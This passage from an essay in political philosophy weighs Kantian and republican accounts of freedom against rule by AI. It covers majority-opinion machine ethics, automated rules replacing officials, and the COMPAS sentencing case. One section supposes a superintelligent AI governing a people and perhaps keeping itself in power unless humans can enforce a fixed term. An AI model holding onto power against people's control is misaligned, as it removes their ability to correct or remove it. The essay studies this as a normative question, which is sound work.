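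The AI would also have to apply Kant's test correctly, by asking what laws a whole people could agree to. Finding out what most people want does not answer that question. Wright criticises a proposal in machine ethics to rely on majority opinion. In the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and some of the researchers later suggested that machines could make moral decisions by aggregating such opinions. Among other things, respondents preferred to spare people of higher status over people of lower status, and fit people over large people. Wright objects that a car acting on these preferences would fail to treat people as equals, and that a majority acting outside the rule of law has no more authority than a king. The same objections would apply, on a larger scale, to an AI that governed by opinion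 poll.

On Taylor's reading, Kant's monarch has a reason to reform because he needs educated subjects and taxes. A superintelligence may need neither, so whether it handed over power would depend on its design. Its builders could give it a fixed term and require the people's consent for any extension. If the people could enforce that term, the AI would be closer to an official than a monarch. Otherwise, they would be relying on it to leave. An AI without a power of choice could not have a duty to leave, so the duty to end its rule would fall on anyone still able to change the AI.

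Kant's view can therefore extend to an AI only in a weak form. People might have reason to put up with an AI regime that kept the peace when nothing else could, if it governed by laws they could have made themselves and was preparing them to take over. Pettit could agree that they should put up with it, but he would say that it dominated them for as long as it was able to keep itself in power.

### Automated rules in place of officials

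In the last arrangement, a state replaces officials' judgment with automated rules, as when red-light cameras issue tickets that police officers used to write. Sparks and Jayaram argue that this can make people freer in the republican sense, because officials' discretion is itself a source of domination. Pettit, by contrast, thinks discretion is harmless if people can contest the decision, officials have earned trust, citizens share control of the law and the law rests on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram's counterexample is a rule that lets police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The rule might meet all of Pettit's conditions, but because it is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer who applied it, so the person searched is still subject to that officer's will, whether good or bad.

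They argue that an automated system has no will for anyone to be subject to. It applies the same rule every time, and nobody gains anything by flattering it. In a footnote, they exclude highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, so their argument does not support rule by a superintelligence.

The obvious objection is that the system carries out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this objection for a bank whose lending algorithm serves the bankers, if customers can't contest its decisions and had no influence over the people who adopted it. They think a public system is different if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept. They add that even a rule imposed from above is better than case-by-case power, because people who know the rule can plan around it. *Digital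 Domination* adopts their conditions and argues that the representatives would have to be international for companies operating across borders.

These conditions have to cover later changes to the system as well as its introduction. In a welfare office with 500 caseworkers, each can treat a few claimants badly. If a program replaces them, one engineer may be able to cut everybody's payments by changing a number. The claimants then depend on the engineer instead of a caseworker's mood, as users depend on whoever writes the Model Spec. Automation reduces domination only if the public controls the engineer more firmly than it controlled the caseworkers.

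A Kantian sees less to gain from automation. An official who applies a public law, like the honest tax inspector, is not anyone's master, even if the law leaves room for judgment. Automation might still prevent bribery and favouritism. The Kantian would mainly want to know whether the automated rule was really public.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. As Rost recounts, the developer protected the program's workings as a trade secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and ruled that it could inform sentences but not determine them. If the program did determine a sentence, a Kantian could object that a company's secret formula is not public law, and a republican could object that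 defendants cannot contest what they are not allowed to see. The court's compromise works only as long as judges exercise their own judgment, which Rost thinks they can do while the program is not much better at the task than they are.

Sparks and Jayaram also admit to some unease about their own proposal, since being sent to prison by a machine would disturb people even if the sentence was just. One explanation is that a human judge could have been the defendant, while a machine could not. They doubt that this is enough, because if a society chose its lifelong rulers by lottery in childhood, their rule would not be democratic even though anyone could have won. They prefer the explanation that people can blame and resent a judge, and a judge can feel it, which gives those who live under the law some hold over those who apply it. People can criticise a machine, but they can't sensibly resent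 it.

They are not sure how much this matters to freedom. A Kantian has a reason to think it matters to law, since public offices belong to persons who can be held responsible for what they do. A Kantian state could let a machine work out the sentence, but a judge would have to adopt it and answer for it. Pettit's account does not clearly require this. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that people could appeal from one automated system to another. If such appeals worked and citizens controlled both systems, a republican might not object to a fully automated court.
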